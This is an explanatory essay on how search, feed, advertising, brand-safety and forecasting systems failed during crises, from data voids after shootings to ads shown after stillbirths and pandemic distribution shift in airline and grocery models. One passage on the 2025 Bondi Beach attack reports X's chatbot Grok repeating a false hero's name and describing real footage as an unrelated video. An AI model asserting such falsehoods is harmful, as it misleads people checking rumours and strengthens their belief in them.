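Another advantage of the name "Ali al-Shakati" was that search engines could find almost nothing under it before 29 July 2024. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft called this situation a data void. When little reliable material exists for a search term, whatever somebody posts first fills the results. Golebiewski and the researcher danah boyd develop the idea in *Data Voids* (2019).

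Breaking news creates voids quickly. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a tiny community in Texas. Until then, hardly anyone had searched for the place, and the results were mostly maps and automatically generated pages. Then many people searched at once, before reporters had published much. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people used those hours to spread posts linking the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing protest movement. The void closed as news organisations published more.

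A search engine can rank well by its own measures and still show people unreliable pages in a sudden crisis, because it can only rank pages that exist, and there may be no reliable one yet. This is a distribution shift, as the searches and the pages both change within minutes. Predicting clicks more accurately would not supply the missing page. The system could show fewer results, or none, but a target based on clicks does not reward this.

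On 1 October 2017, a gunman fired on a music festival in Las Vegas, killing 58 people that night. Users of the message board 4chan named the wrong man as the killer. When people searched Google for that man's name, 4chan threads appeared in the "Top Stories" panel, which normally contains news articles.

Google told reporters that the error affected a small number of searches and that its algorithm replaced the threads within hours. The company said it weighs a site's authority against a page's freshness, and admitted that it had got the balance wrong. Freshness is usually a good guide in a news panel, but for a name with no news coverage, ranking by freshness favoured posts by the people who had made up the accusation.

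Users of 4chan invented the story, and most people who searched Google for the man's name had presumably already heard the rumour. But Google's software displayed a message-board thread under a heading that made it look like journalism.

Facebook made a similar mistake on its page for people to tell their families they were safe. The page linked to a blog called Alt-Right News, which blamed the same innocent man. Facebook said its security staff spotted and removed the posts, but with a delay of some minutes, during which people took screenshots.

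### The "crisis actor" video after Parkland

On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. David Hogg, a pupil who survived, gave many interviews calling for gun control. A week after the shooting, the top video on YouTube's Trending page in the United States accused Hogg of being an actor. It had more than 200,000 views when YouTube removed it for breaking its harassment rules.

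The video's title was false, but the footage was a real television report from the previous summer, which showed Hogg as a witness to an argument on a Californian beach. YouTube said its system had misclassified the video because it contained footage from an authoritative news source.

Parkland doesn't fit the definition of a data void well, although people often discuss the two together. By then, news organisations had published a huge amount about Hogg, and nobody had to search to find the video. YouTube's software failed because it used footage from a broadcaster as a shortcut for judging quality, so it treated the clip as reliable even though whoever uploaded it wasn't subject to the broadcaster's editing.

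The number of views the video had before it reached the Trending page would help separate the users' contribution from YouTube's. The total number of views doesn't, because being at the top of the page brings a video more views, which could help keep it there.

### Vaccine searches on Amazon, and videos on YouTube

The pandemic lasted long enough for researchers to design proper tests. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), Juneja and Mitra examined Amazon, where many people looked for books about health. They ran 48 searches on vaccine topics for 15 consecutive days without logging in, so that personal history could not affect the results. They labelled the products as promoting misinformation, debunking it or doing neither.

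Misinformation made up 10.47% of the search results. Position mattered too, because shoppers look mostly at the top of a page. To allow for this, Juneja and Mitra used a score that weights each result by its rank. If a page has n results, and x is 1 for a product that promotes misinformation, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for one that debunks it, then

score = Σ x × (n − rank + 1) ÷ [n(n + 1)/2]

A page that lists a misleading book first, a neutral one second and a debunking one third scores (3 + 0 − 1)/6, or 0.33. Swapping the first and third books changes the score to −0.33, although the page still offers the same three books. Juneja and Mitra found that Amazon tended to rank misleading products above debunking ones.

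In a second experiment, researchers gave new accounts different histories. Some accounts clicked on misleading products or added them to the basket, while others did the same with neutral or debunking products. Amazon then recommended more misinformation to the first group. Their homepages contained more misinformation after they clicked on a misleading product than after they added one to the basket.

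This design separates the user's influence from the system's much better than a view count can. The researchers controlled everything the accounts did, so the differences between the recommendations came from Amazon's software, although sellers still supplied the books and other customers' purchases presumably influenced the ranking. The searches covered established vaccines, such as the one against measles, mumps and rubella, because no Covid vaccine was yet on sale. The results show how Amazon treated an old controversy during the pandemic, but are weaker evidence of how it handled a new one.

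Papadamou and colleagues compared old and new topics on YouTube in *"It Is Just a Flu"* (2022). They collected about 6,600 videos on Covid-19, masks, vaccination and the flat-Earth theory, and trained a classifier that recognised pseudoscience with 79% accuracy. YouTube suggested more pseudoscience on the old topics than on Covid-19. Pseudoscience was also more common in search results than on the homepage or in the suggestions beside a video.

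That result suggests that new topics are not always the most dangerous. A data void may last for hours, but the subject of this study had filled the news for months, and YouTube was watching it closely. Anti-vaccination films, by contrast, had been accumulating on the site for years.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

On 14 December 2025, a father and son shot and killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, disarmed one of them, but false posts soon credited an invented man called Crabtree.

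After the Sydney shooting, one claim about the hero's identity drew more than 100 million views, according to The Journal's *Conspiracies, false identities, and AI feature in misinformation shared after Sydney shooting*. In *Fake Minns, Altered Images and Psyop Theories*, an analysis for The Guardian, Taylor found X's For You page full of false details about the attack. This is first-hand evidence that the ranked feed showed such posts, but Taylor does not compare it with the Following feed.

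Users also wrote corrections in Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checks. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* counted 358 notes on the subject in three days. On the day of the attack, more than 11% of all notes written concerned al-Ahmed. That figure measures volunteers' effort and is weak evidence of how many readers saw a correction.

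X's chatbot, Grok, repeated the false name. It also described real footage of al-Ahmed disarming the gunman as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. The platform's own software wrote this false description, so there is no need to separate the effect of users' sharing from that of the system's ranking. Someone who asked a chatbot to check a rumour could become more confident in it.

The day after the Bondi Beach attack, researchers from the Combat Antisemitism Movement (CAM), a campaign group, searched a social media platform for "Mossad", the name of Israel's intelligence agency, and read the first 30 posts in English. CAM's *Bondi Beach Hanukkah Massacre Triggers Online Surge of Anti-Israel Conspiracy Claims* (2025) classed 15 of them as spreading conspiracy theories about the attack. This is a small sample from a single search. Many people who searched for "Mossad" that day would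 already have heard the theory, and a search for "Bondi" might have produced quite different results.

Reports on such events also use "amplify" in two senses. Amnesty mostly used it for ranking, but an expert quoted in AAP's *Patterns of misinformation swirl around Bondi massacre* was referring to people reposting claims when he or she observed that accounts outside Australia did most of the amplifying of claims that linked the attack to Pakistan or Israel. People overseas might have found those claims through friends or through For You, and the location of the accounts is not enough to tell which.

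### Southampton and Belfast, 2026

The evidence on the 2026 disorder is even weaker. In July the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate published figures in *Flood warning* on viral posts about five themes, including riots in Belfast and the case of Henry Nowak, a student whose killing in Southampton preceded disorder there. For each theme, the report charted the reach of the most viral post by each of several far-right agitators.

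Picking the most viral posts guarantees large numbers and leaves out the many posts that few people saw. The group attributes the reach partly to platforms that reward outrage. The feed experiments on X support that explanation in general, but the group's charts include no comparison with an unranked feed. Synthetic accounts could provide one, though researchers would need to have them running before the disorder began.

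## What did advertising systems do around violence, illness and bereavement?

The Tech Transparency Project (2021), an American watchdog, already had a test account on Facebook when supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It was using the account to see what Facebook showed people on the far right. The watchdog gave the account the profile of a 32-year-old man in Covington, Kentucky, and followed more than 75 pages and groups that shared pro-Trump memes, false claims about the election or calls for violence. A week after the riot, the project's director showed the account's feed to BuzzFeed News. The feed included adverts for body armour, gun holsters and rifle accessories.

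### Body armour beside the Capitol riot

An advert for holsters ran above a post falsely claiming that the election had been stolen. An advert for a torch and laser pointer that clips onto a semi-automatic rifle appeared next to a post from a group promoting the boogaloo movement, whose members advocate civil war.

According to Facebook's information panel, the holster seller had asked only to reach adults in the United States, so it had not targeted extremists. Any closer matching must have come from Facebook's own software, which had inferred from the activity of the account shown the ad that its owner was interested in Donald Trump, the Republican Party and American football.

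The auction could easily direct holster adverts to militia followers without anyone at either company choosing that. Suppose the seller bids $1 per click, and the software predicts that 0.5% of adults will click but 3% of people who follow militia pages will. Each showing of the advert is then worth half a cent for most people and 3 cents for militia followers. If a shoe advert is worth 1 cent for everyone, most people see shoes and militia followers see holsters.

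Other advertisers chose a narrower audience. The Markup (2021) found that two adverts had targeted people whom Facebook classed as interested in Trump. One was connected with the Three Percenters, an anti-government militia, and the other was for a video site promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory.

The watchdog did not set up a second account for comparison. A 32-year-old in Covington who followed football but no militias might have seen the same holster adverts. The position of the adverts is also weak evidence. If half the posts in a feed concern the riot or the election, and adverts are placed between posts at random, then 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of the adverts will appear next to at least one such post. It matters more that this account received the adverts at all, but one account cannot show how often that happened to real people.

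Facebook's staff had noticed the problem before the press did. On Monday 11 January an employee flagged an armoured vest advert that pictured a rifle, and called it "at best terrible timing". A reviewer replied that it did not break enough rules to be removed. Facebook banned adverts for guns, ammunition and silencers, but not for vests or holsters. Another employee worried that people would think the company was profiting from the riot or encouraging another.

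Three senators and four attorneys general complained on 15 January. The next day Facebook banned adverts for weapon accessories and protective equipment in the United States until at least 22 January, two days after the presidential inauguration. Rosen and Bickert (2021), in *Our Preparations Ahead of Inauguration Day*, attributed the ban to "an abundance of caution". BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Pauses Ads For Gun Accessories And Military Gear* reported that a spokesperson thanked employees, reporters and policymakers for raising the concern. On 17 January the watchdog still found an advert for bulletproof armour and backpacks, this time beside a suggestion to follow a Three Percenters page.

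The ban came after ten days and applied to everyone in the country, including security guards who wanted a vest for work. But it did not require the software to recognise militia members, or any change to what the auction rewards.

### Google's rule on sensitive events

Google already had a rule on advertising around tragic events, and has rewritten it several times. *Updates to Inappropriate content Policy (March 2020)* (2020) forbade content that might capitalise on, or lack "reasonable sensitivity" towards, a disaster, a conflict, a death, a public health emergency or another tragic event. *Update to Inappropriate content policy (October 2020)* (2020) narrowed this to adverts that might profit from an event "with significant social, cultural, or political impact", and dropped both the word "death" and the sensitivity requirement.

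The present definition dates from Google's *Update to Inappropriate content policy (February 2024)* (2024). A sensitive event is now an unforeseen event or development that creates a significant risk to Google's ability to provide reliable information and to reduce insensitive or exploitative content in prominent or money-making features. Google's *Sensitive events* lists examples of what the company prohibits:

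- products or services that exploit, dismiss or condone the event, including price gouging;
- keywords related to the event, if the advertiser uses them to attract extra traffic;
- claims that victims caused their own tragedy or deserve no help.

Google "may take a variety of actions" during an event, which leaves it free to decide what to do and for how long. In March and early April 2020, it temporarily banned adverts that used terms related to COVID-19, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). A week after the Capitol riot, it paused all political adverts and planned to keep the pause until at least 21 January. Morris (2021) reported in *Political ads are coming back to Google* that it lifted the pause on 24 February.

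These examples mostly concern what an advert contains or sells. A holster advert that never mentions a riot might comply with the rule, no matter who sees it. The rule also covers only public events, so it doesn't apply to one family's loss.

### How a word list blocks an advert

Facebook's software put adverts where they looked like an endorsement or a provocation. Many advertisers fear exactly that, and use brand-safety blocking, software that keeps their adverts off pages containing listed words or topics. With a simple word list, it works like this:

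1. An advertiser or its agency lists words to avoid, such as "attack" or "death".
2. A brand-safety company's software scans news pages and flags any that contain a listed word.
3. When a reader opens a flagged page, the software that buys space for the advertiser does not bid in the auction.
4. If the check happens only after the auction, the software hides the winning advert. On the front page of *The New York Times*, it once showed a picture of clouds instead.

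Smith, Grossman and colleagues explain in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* that outsiders cannot see the refusals to bid because they happen between the companies' servers. An editor may therefore see only that a story earned little.

Advertisers use lists of blocked words to avoid pages that would embarrass the brand, but these lists identify such pages poorly even in normal times. A British newspaper lost adverts on an article about wildlife at Chernobyl because it contained the word "disaster". Word blocking becomes less accurate in a crisis, because the same few words appear in most of the news, including the practical advice that people need.

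### Pandemic and protest news in 2020

The number of advertisers blocking the keyword "coronavirus" rose from almost none in December 2019 to more than 3,000 by mid-March 2020. BuzzFeed News' *Coronavirus Ad Blocking Is Starving Some News Sites Of Revenue* reports figures for one large global brand that spent about $3 million a month on news and technology sites. Keyword-blocking software stopped 3% of the brand's adverts at *The New York Times* in January, 6% in February and 36% in the first three weeks of March. The March figure was 45% at *The Washington Post*, 50% at *The Guardian* and 70% at Canada's Global News.

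The figure at BuzzFeed News itself was 56%, yet its spokesman said the company was "not seeing any issues" from word lists. Both can be true because another advertiser can fill the space. If one advertiser would have paid $5 and the next $4, the publisher loses only $1 when the first advertiser's word list blocks the page. The loss becomes serious when most advertisers block the same word, because few bidders remain.

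Integral Ad Science (2020), the company that blocked the brand's adverts, found no statistically significant change in its overall American block rate between 2019 and early April 2020. It gave three reasons: many lists already included words such as "death", which would have caught the same stories; many advertisers exempted news sites they trusted; and some had moved to software that judges the meaning of a whole page. This is useful evidence against a general collapse, but the average includes January and February, and it could hide a sharp rise at newspapers if it also covers other kinds of site. In a survey of 142 American publishers, IAB's *Coronavirus* (2020) found that news publishers were twice as likely as others to have advertisers block their space over Covid content.

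Blocking of specific coronavirus terms fell by 80% in the United States from mid-March, the chief executive of Integral Ad Science said in an article published by Financial Advisor.

Google was among the advertisers that changed their minds. In *How we’re supporting the news with our marketing*, it admits that it had put "coronavirus" on the blocklist for its own adverts and had been "too conservative". Removing the word put 25% more of its adverts on news pages and, it said, made the campaigns more effective. By Google's own later judgement, the blocking had been a misaligned output.

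Advertisers also avoided news about the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Vice Media Group found that its stories about Floyd and the protests earned 57% less than its other news. Marsha Cooke, the executive who led the research, said in WFAE's *Why Advertisers Won't Run Ads On Black Lives Matter Content* (2020) that advertisers had blocked their ads from stories containing "George Floyd", "Minneapolis", "Black Lives Matter" and even "Black people". She would not name the advertisers, but many companies were publicly supporting the movement at the time.

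Cooke also defended the original purpose of the lists. Few people would want to see a cheerful advert next to a story about grief, and a company that keeps its advert away may be acting decently. But a list that includes "coronavirus" blocks adverts on any page containing the word, whether the page is a report on a funeral or a guide to hospital opening hours.

### What publishers lost

Newsworks, the trade body for Britain's newspaper publishers, predicted that the publishers would lose £50 million if the pandemic lasted another three months. It published the figure to support a campaign against word lists. IAB UK's *#BackdontBlock campaign to support journalism launches* gives the figure but doesn't explain how Newsworks calculated it.

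CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2020) put the losses from February to June at $1.3 billion for American news sites and £86 million for British ones. CHEQ commissioned the study, which it carried out with the University of Baltimore's business school, and it sells AI software as an alternative to word lists. The American figure comes from a short calculation:

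monthly loss = monthly advertising revenue × share of views on Covid stories × share of those adverts blocked

Multiplying $1 billion of monthly revenue by a third of views and a blocking rate of 80% gives a loss of about $264 million a month, or $1.3 billion over five months. The true loss was probably a good deal smaller, because the calculation assumes that no other advertiser fills the space. It also applies the 80% rate to February, when even the heavy-blocking brand in the leaked figures lost only 6% of its placements at *The New York Times*.

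CHEQ's better-known estimate, that word lists cost American publishers $2.8 billion a year before the pandemic, is higher than its own method gives. According to CHEQ, 80% of adverts on news sites are subject to word lists, 40% of the pages are safe, and the lists wrongly block 57% of those safe pages. Multiplying the three gives 18%, or $2.2 billion of the $12 billion that news sites earned from advertising. Leaving out the 80% gives about $2.7 billion, which is close to the published figure. Smith and colleagues repeat the $2.8 billion, and so does a Reuters manager in AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*.

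Vice's 57% figure is better evidence in one respect, because it comes from comparing what stories actually earned. But Vice depends on advertising revenue, so it has an interest in the issue, and word lists may not explain the whole gap.

### Words that stay on the lists

Words associated with a crisis often stay on advertisers' blocklists after it ends. In 2020 Cooke thought that lists still included "Columbine", the site of a 1999 school shooting. The head of the publisher Hearst UK complained that "Manchester" was still on lists after the 2017 concert bombing there. According to the Reuters manager, brands that blocked "Paris" after the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame ended up avoiding coverage of the 2024 Paris Olympics.

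Newsworks' chief executive has more recently seen both cities on blocklists. One advertiser's list has 34,000 words in 22 languages, according to *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse* (Allan, 2026). Allan also cites a study of 22,000 adults in which adverts beside stories about war or crime worked as well as those beside sport and entertainment. But Smith and colleagues note other research which finds that offensive or unsafe surroundings harm a brand, so advertisers have some reason for caution.

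Integral Ad Science says that word lists alone now block only 0.25% of the adverts it handles. In a test by the company, a typical list would have flagged 54% of Reuters news pages that its newer software had cleared. The first figure counts adverts across all the company's business, while the second counts pages on one news site, whether or not any advertiser was using such a list.

Software that analyses the whole page avoids some of the mistakes that word lists make. Digiday's *Vice Media Group on the 'urgent need to reclaim brand safety'* describes a test in which software from the technology company Oracle approved 93% of the Vice pages that a word list had flagged. The software also produced odd results. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* found that an Oracle tool labelled 77% of *The Economist*'s obituaries unsafe, compared with 21%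 of all the magazine's articles. The tool also flagged a piece on molecular biology, probably because biologists call one process programmed cell death.

Smith and colleagues compared how Oracle and two competitors rated 4,352 news articles. Of the articles that received a rating, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one company. The three companies disagreed on 42% of the articles they all rated, so they must have applied different standards or at least one must have made mistakes.

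### How a pregnancy or a death enters a profile

Brand-safety software checks only the page where an advert would appear, so someone who has just read a friend's obituary can open a recipe site a minute later and see whatever adverts are targeted at their profile.

Besides its own customers and website visitors, an advertiser can choose audiences that the platform has prepared, such as the "life events" groups in Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*. A pregnancy can enter a profile by all these routes:

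1. A woman searches for early symptoms and looks at cots on a baby shop's website. The site's tracking code adds her to the shop's audience of recent visitors.
2. She opens a gift registry and enters her email address and due date. The shop uploads its customer list to an advertising platform, which matches the address to her account.
3. The platform's own software infers from her activity that she is likely to buy baby goods. Each advert she clicks strengthens the estimate.
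4. When the due date passes, the shop switches from maternity clothes to nappies and pushchairs.

If she loses the baby, nothing reverses these steps. She is unlikely to write to the shop, and the platform's only signal may be that she has stopped browsing. Suppose a hundred women on the list are expecting and two have a stillbirth. Both stop looking at baby goods for a fortnight, but so do 20 of the others, who are busy or have bought everything they need. A system that maximises clicks will keep showing pushchairs to all 22, because 20 of them are still expecting.

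A death in the family can be just as hard to detect. A man who ordered flowers for his mother last spring looks like a good prospect to the florist this spring, because the florist has no record that she died in the autumn.

### Eric Meyer and Gillian Brockell

The web designer Eric Meyer's six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, died of brain cancer in June 2014. That December, Facebook was promoting Year in Review, a feature that collected a user's pictures from the past year. Meyer had avoided it, but Facebook put a sample in his feed with Rebecca's face in the middle and drawings of people dancing around it.

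In a blog post on Christmas Eve, Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". He blamed code that worked well for most people but took no account of those who had had a terrible year, and he did not think anyone had meant to hurt him. He suggested that Facebook wait for users to agree to a preview before showing them a picture, which would not require it to know who was grieving. Facebook's product manager for the feature apologised.

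The advert in Meyer's case was for one of Facebook's own features. Gillian Brockell, a journalist at *The Washington Post*, described ordinary commercial adverts in an open letter to technology companies in December 2018, after her son was stillborn. She accepted that her hashtags, searches and clicks on maternity clothes had given the companies plenty of evidence that she was pregnant. But the baby adverts continued even after she had searched for why a baby might stop moving, gone silent for days and announced the stillbirth to friends, who answered with crying emojis.

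When Brockell marked these adverts as irrelevant, she began to see others for nursing bras and pushchairs. She concluded that the software had treated her answer as a sign that the baby had arrived. That is possible, though her due date alone could have produced the same change. She had left several traces of her loss online, so the usual explanation, that a loss leaves no trace, does not fit. Either the systems did not connect those traces or nobody had built anything to act on them.

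### Research on loss and unwanted reminders

Many people leave fewer traces than Brockell did. For a peer-reviewed 2018 paper, Nazanin Andalibi and Andrea Forte interviewed 27 American women who used social media and had recently lost a pregnancy. The women found it hard to decide whether to tell people on Facebook. Some first wrote anonymously elsewhere, and awareness campaigns encouraged others who would otherwise have stayed silent. The study did not measure adverts, but it suggests that a system that relied on announcements would miss many losses and detect others late.

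In 2019, Anthony Pinter, Jed Brubaker and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had unexpectedly come across upsetting reminders of former partners on Facebook. The site resurfaced old photographs as memories and suggested friends connected with the former partner. Even after people removed their direct connection, the former partner often still appeared through mutual friends. A bereaved person who hides one photograph may face the same difficulty, since relatives will have posted others. However, break-ups differ from bereavement, and 19 interviews cannot show how common such encounters are.

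There is little evidence that advertisers deliberately target people bereaved by disasters or shootings. Meyer and Brockell describe a different wrong, in which systems failed to detect a death.

### Opt-outs and platform rules

After Brockell's letter, a Facebook executive told her about a setting that hid adverts on parenting. In 2022 Google began letting people limit adverts about pregnancy and parenting. These settings help, but a grieving person has to find them, usually after the adverts have started. Each works only within one company's system, so it does not stop emails from a baby shop. A topic can also be too narrow, because an advert for a family holiday may hurt as much as one for a cot.

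Google also restricts advertisers directly. Those who sell products in its sensitive categories cannot use their own lists of customers or website visitors to choose an audience. An earlier version of the policy explained the restriction for one group of categories by saying that adverts should not exploit people's "difficulties or struggles". The restriction depends on the product, but an everyday product such as a pushchair becomes painful to see only because of something that has happened to the person looking at it.

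### O'Carroll v. Meta

Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, sued Meta in 2022 to make it stop profiling her for advertising altogether. In 2017 Facebook had begun showing her adverts about babies before she had told people close to her that she was pregnant. Her case relied on a rule in British data protection law that lets anyone object to the use of their data for direct marketing and requires the company to stop once they do.

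Meta replied that its adverts were not direct marketing, because advertisers reached groups of at least a hundred people rather than individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, supported O'Carroll's reading. In March 2025, shortly before the trial, Meta settled and agreed to stop using her data to target adverts at her.

An objection of this kind would suit bereaved people better than a topic setting, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which adverts will hurt or software to work out that someone has died. But the settlement covered only O'Carroll, and no court ruled on the argument. Later that year, Meta offered British users a version of Facebook and Instagram without adverts for a monthly fee.

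### Adverts in chatbots

People may tell a chatbot about a miscarriage before they tell their friends, so a chatbot company can know about the loss when a baby shop does not. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it said the adverts would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

The protection depends on how the software classifies a conversation. It should recognise a question about recovering from a stillbirth as sensitive, but a question about how to return an unused cot looks like shopping, and a cot advert beside it would normally count as relevant. To hold that advert back, the system would have to use a stored record of the earlier conversation, and some people would rather it kept no record of their loss.

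## When do the systems' predictions fail?

When a family sees a pushchair advert after a stillbirth, the system's prediction has become wrong for one household. In March 2020, predictions became wrong for millions of customers at once, and several companies recorded the size of the errors. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) examines one model at a large international airline.

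### An airline model that ended up guessing

An airline used software to price add-ons, optional extras such as a choice of seat. In such systems, one model estimates how likely a customer is to buy the extra, and a second stage turns the estimate into a price. The airline's purchase model was trained on bookings made between March and December 2019. Its AUC fell from 75% in training to 50% in use.

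AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people. Here, it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen customer who bought the extra than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. Suppose the model scored two buyers at 0.6 and 0.3, and two non-buyers at 0.4 and 0.1. The buyer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. The airline's model had an AUC of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

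The airline's tests before release did not reveal that its predictions would fail, because all the test data came from 2019. The tests used cross-validation, in which developers hide part of the data, train the system on the rest, check its predictions on the hidden part, and repeat with a different part hidden.

AUC also misses some errors. If a shock halved every customer's chance of buying, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the airline would sell half as many extras as it expected. *COTTI* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site. The model with the best AUC predicted about 94 purchases for every 100 that happened. A simpler model with a lower AUC predicted about 105, which was slightly closer.

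### What changed in the bookings

Garg and his co-authors compared bookings from before March 2020 with those from March to September. During the pandemic, people booked closer to departure, more of them travelled alone, and more bought one-way tickets. Stays and flights also became shorter.

These five shifts do not reflect five separate changes in behaviour. The data record a one-way ticket as a stay of zero days, so a rise in one-way tickets changes both the ticket-type and length-of-stay inputs. The flights became shorter because the airline had moved to shorter routes.

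The AUC could have fallen because of covariate shift, a change in the inputs without any change in how customers respond to an offer. If nearly everyone books alone, one way and at the last minute, the model gives nearly everyone the same score and has little basis for ranking them. There would also be concept drift if solo travellers had become less willing to pay for a seat. The fall in AUC doesn't distinguish between the two, so the researchers tried a separate method for each.

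### Subset scanning

Subset scanning finds groups of new records whose inputs would have been unusual in the old data. It works roughly like this:

1. Use the old bookings to work out how common each value of each input was.
2. Give every value in the new bookings a p-value, which is the chance of seeing something at least that unusual if nothing has changed.
3. Choose a cut-off α, such as 5%, and count the values that fall below it. If nothing has changed, about 5% of them should.
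4. Search for the combination of bookings and inputs that exceeds this share most convincingly.

For a group of N values, of which a share s falls below the cut-off, the usual form of the score that Garg and colleagues chose is

score = N × [s ln(s/α) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − α))]

When 20% of values fall below a 5% cut-off, the score is about 140 for a group of 1,000 values but only 14 for a group of 100, because a small group is more likely to look odd by chance.

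None of these steps uses information about who bought anything. An airline can therefore scan a batch of bookings as soon as it has one, but the scan can't show whether customers have become more or less likely to buy.

### Causal forests

A causal forest estimates how much an event changed an outcome for each kind of customer. Let D be 0 for bookings before the pandemic and 1 for bookings during it. For customers with characteristics x, the estimated effect on purchases Y is

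τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, D = 1] − E[Y | X = x, D = 0]

The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which splits customers into groups using questions such as "Did they book less than a week ahead?" The questions are chosen to separate people whose buying changed a lot from people whose buying changed little. Within each final group, the method compares the purchase rates before and during the pandemic, then averages the results over the trees. If 30% of solo travellers bought a seat before the pandemic and 12% did so during it, the effect for them is −18 percentage points.

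This comparison needs purchase records from after the shock. Garg and colleagues trained the method on all bookings from March to August 2020, six months of pandemic data, before testing it on bookings from September. The estimated effect of the pandemic also includes the effects of anything else that changed in March, such as the airline's new timetable.

The data take so long to collect because a precise estimate requires many bookings. The standard error of a purchase rate r, measured on n bookings, is √(r(1 − r)/n). For a rate of 20%, that is 8 percentage points with 25 bookings and 2 points with 400. An airline that wants the smaller error for each of twenty kinds of customer needs 8,000 bookings, which take longer to collect when ticket sales have collapsed.

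### The simulation and the proposed pipeline

Garg and colleagues also tried both methods on simulated customers choosing seats on ten long-distance flights. They created the shock by changing how often customers arrived. Subset scanning flagged 26.01% of the new records as unusual. The causal forest classed 23.26% as more likely to lead to a purchase than before and 0.56% as less likely.

The paper concluded that the forest performed better, but its simulation is weak evidence for that. The percentages measure different things, and the paper doesn't give the true number of changed records to compare them with. The forest had also trained on 40% of the new records, which a live system would not have when a shock begins. Scanning did have a clear weakness, though. It flagged the extreme booking times and missed the period when most of the new customers arrived.

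For live use, Garg and colleagues propose running the methods in sequence before the purchase model makes its prediction. The airline would scan each batch of bookings. If the share of unusual ones stayed above a chosen threshold for long enough, it would use the accumulated data to train a causal forest, which could then check bookings as they came in. After confirming a shift, the airline could retrain its model with different weights on the shifted bookings, build a separate model for each new pattern, or price by expert-written rules. Garg and colleagues had not yet tested any of these remedies.

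### News readers who became easier to predict

A crisis doesn't always make people harder to predict. In *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender on clicks from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, separately for one week in November 2019 and one week in each of three pandemic waves. The model's top ten suggestions included the reader's next article 27.7% of the time in the 2019 week, 37.4% in the first wave and about 38% in the later waves.

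The likely reason is that readers had concentrated on fewer articles. The recommendations also became more alike. Kolb and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of keywords two recommended articles shared by the total number of distinct keywords in the pair. The average rose from 0.006 before the pandemic to 0.080 in the first wave, then fell to 0.014 by the third. They call the increase a filter bubble, but even articles picked at random would have had more in common, because the newspaper was publishing far more about the virus.

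The study shows that a model trained on one week of crisis behaviour can predict other clicks from the same week. Nobody tested the November model on clicks from March, so the study can't show how badly an outdated model would have done.

### Empty shelves

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, predicts whether an item will be on the shelf when its shopper reaches the store. The company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports that the number of ordered items its shoppers found dropped by nearly 30% in early March 2020.

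*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports a fall from 93% to 61%. These figures probably measure how often groceries were found, though they are easy to mistake for the model's accuracy. Instacart's technology chief gave almost the same numbers for the "found rate", meaning how often an item is on the shelf where it should be. According to Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, that rate was usually above 90% before the pandemic and dropped to 60% in late March.

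The found rate depends on what customers order as well as on the model. If customers order pasta that the app has correctly marked as unlikely to be in stock, the rate falls even though the prediction was right. Instacart does say in a later article that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew, but it gives no figure.

Empty shelves also distort the data that a shop would use to correct its forecasts. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, describe the problem of censored demand, in which

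recorded sales = the smaller of demand and stock

Sales records understate demand when a product sells out. If 200 people want toilet paper and the shop has 60 packs, the till records 60 sales. A model retrained on this number will estimate demand at 60, and the shop may order too little again. One correction uses the rate of sales before the stock ran out. If the 60 packs sold in the first three hours of a twelve-hour day, demand may have been about 240, or less if a queue had formed before opening. Records of completed rides also leave out people who wanted a ride but couldn't get one.

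Panic buying can also lead a model to infer the wrong causes. During the pandemic, people shopped less often and bought more each time. Adulyasak and colleagues point out that software could attribute the larger purchases to whatever promotion was running and recommend repeating it.

### Retraining

The simplest remedy is to retrain the same model on newer data. Engineers can do this without working out what has changed, but they have to decide how much of the old data to keep.

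Instacart had used the previous 30 days of data to predict what was in stock, but it cut that to a week or even three days. It also ran the model every hour. By June 2020 the model's accuracy had recovered from 61% to about 85%, according to Vanian, though restocked shelves must have helped.

The restaurant delivery company DoorDash had a model for predicting orders that badly underestimated demand when pandemic restrictions began. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, found that training on a full year of data worked much better than training on eight weeks, although Cai had expected older data to do harm. Using fewer records from before the pandemic made no difference or made the forecasts worse. In a three-week test, the new model's forecasts fell within the company's target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. Cai had also improved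 the inputs, for instance by adding the day of the week, so the longer history doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Both companies may have been right. Knowing whether a shop had flour last month is little help in predicting whether it has flour today, but people still order dinner in the evening during a pandemic. DoorDash published its results in September 2020, about six months after the first restrictions.

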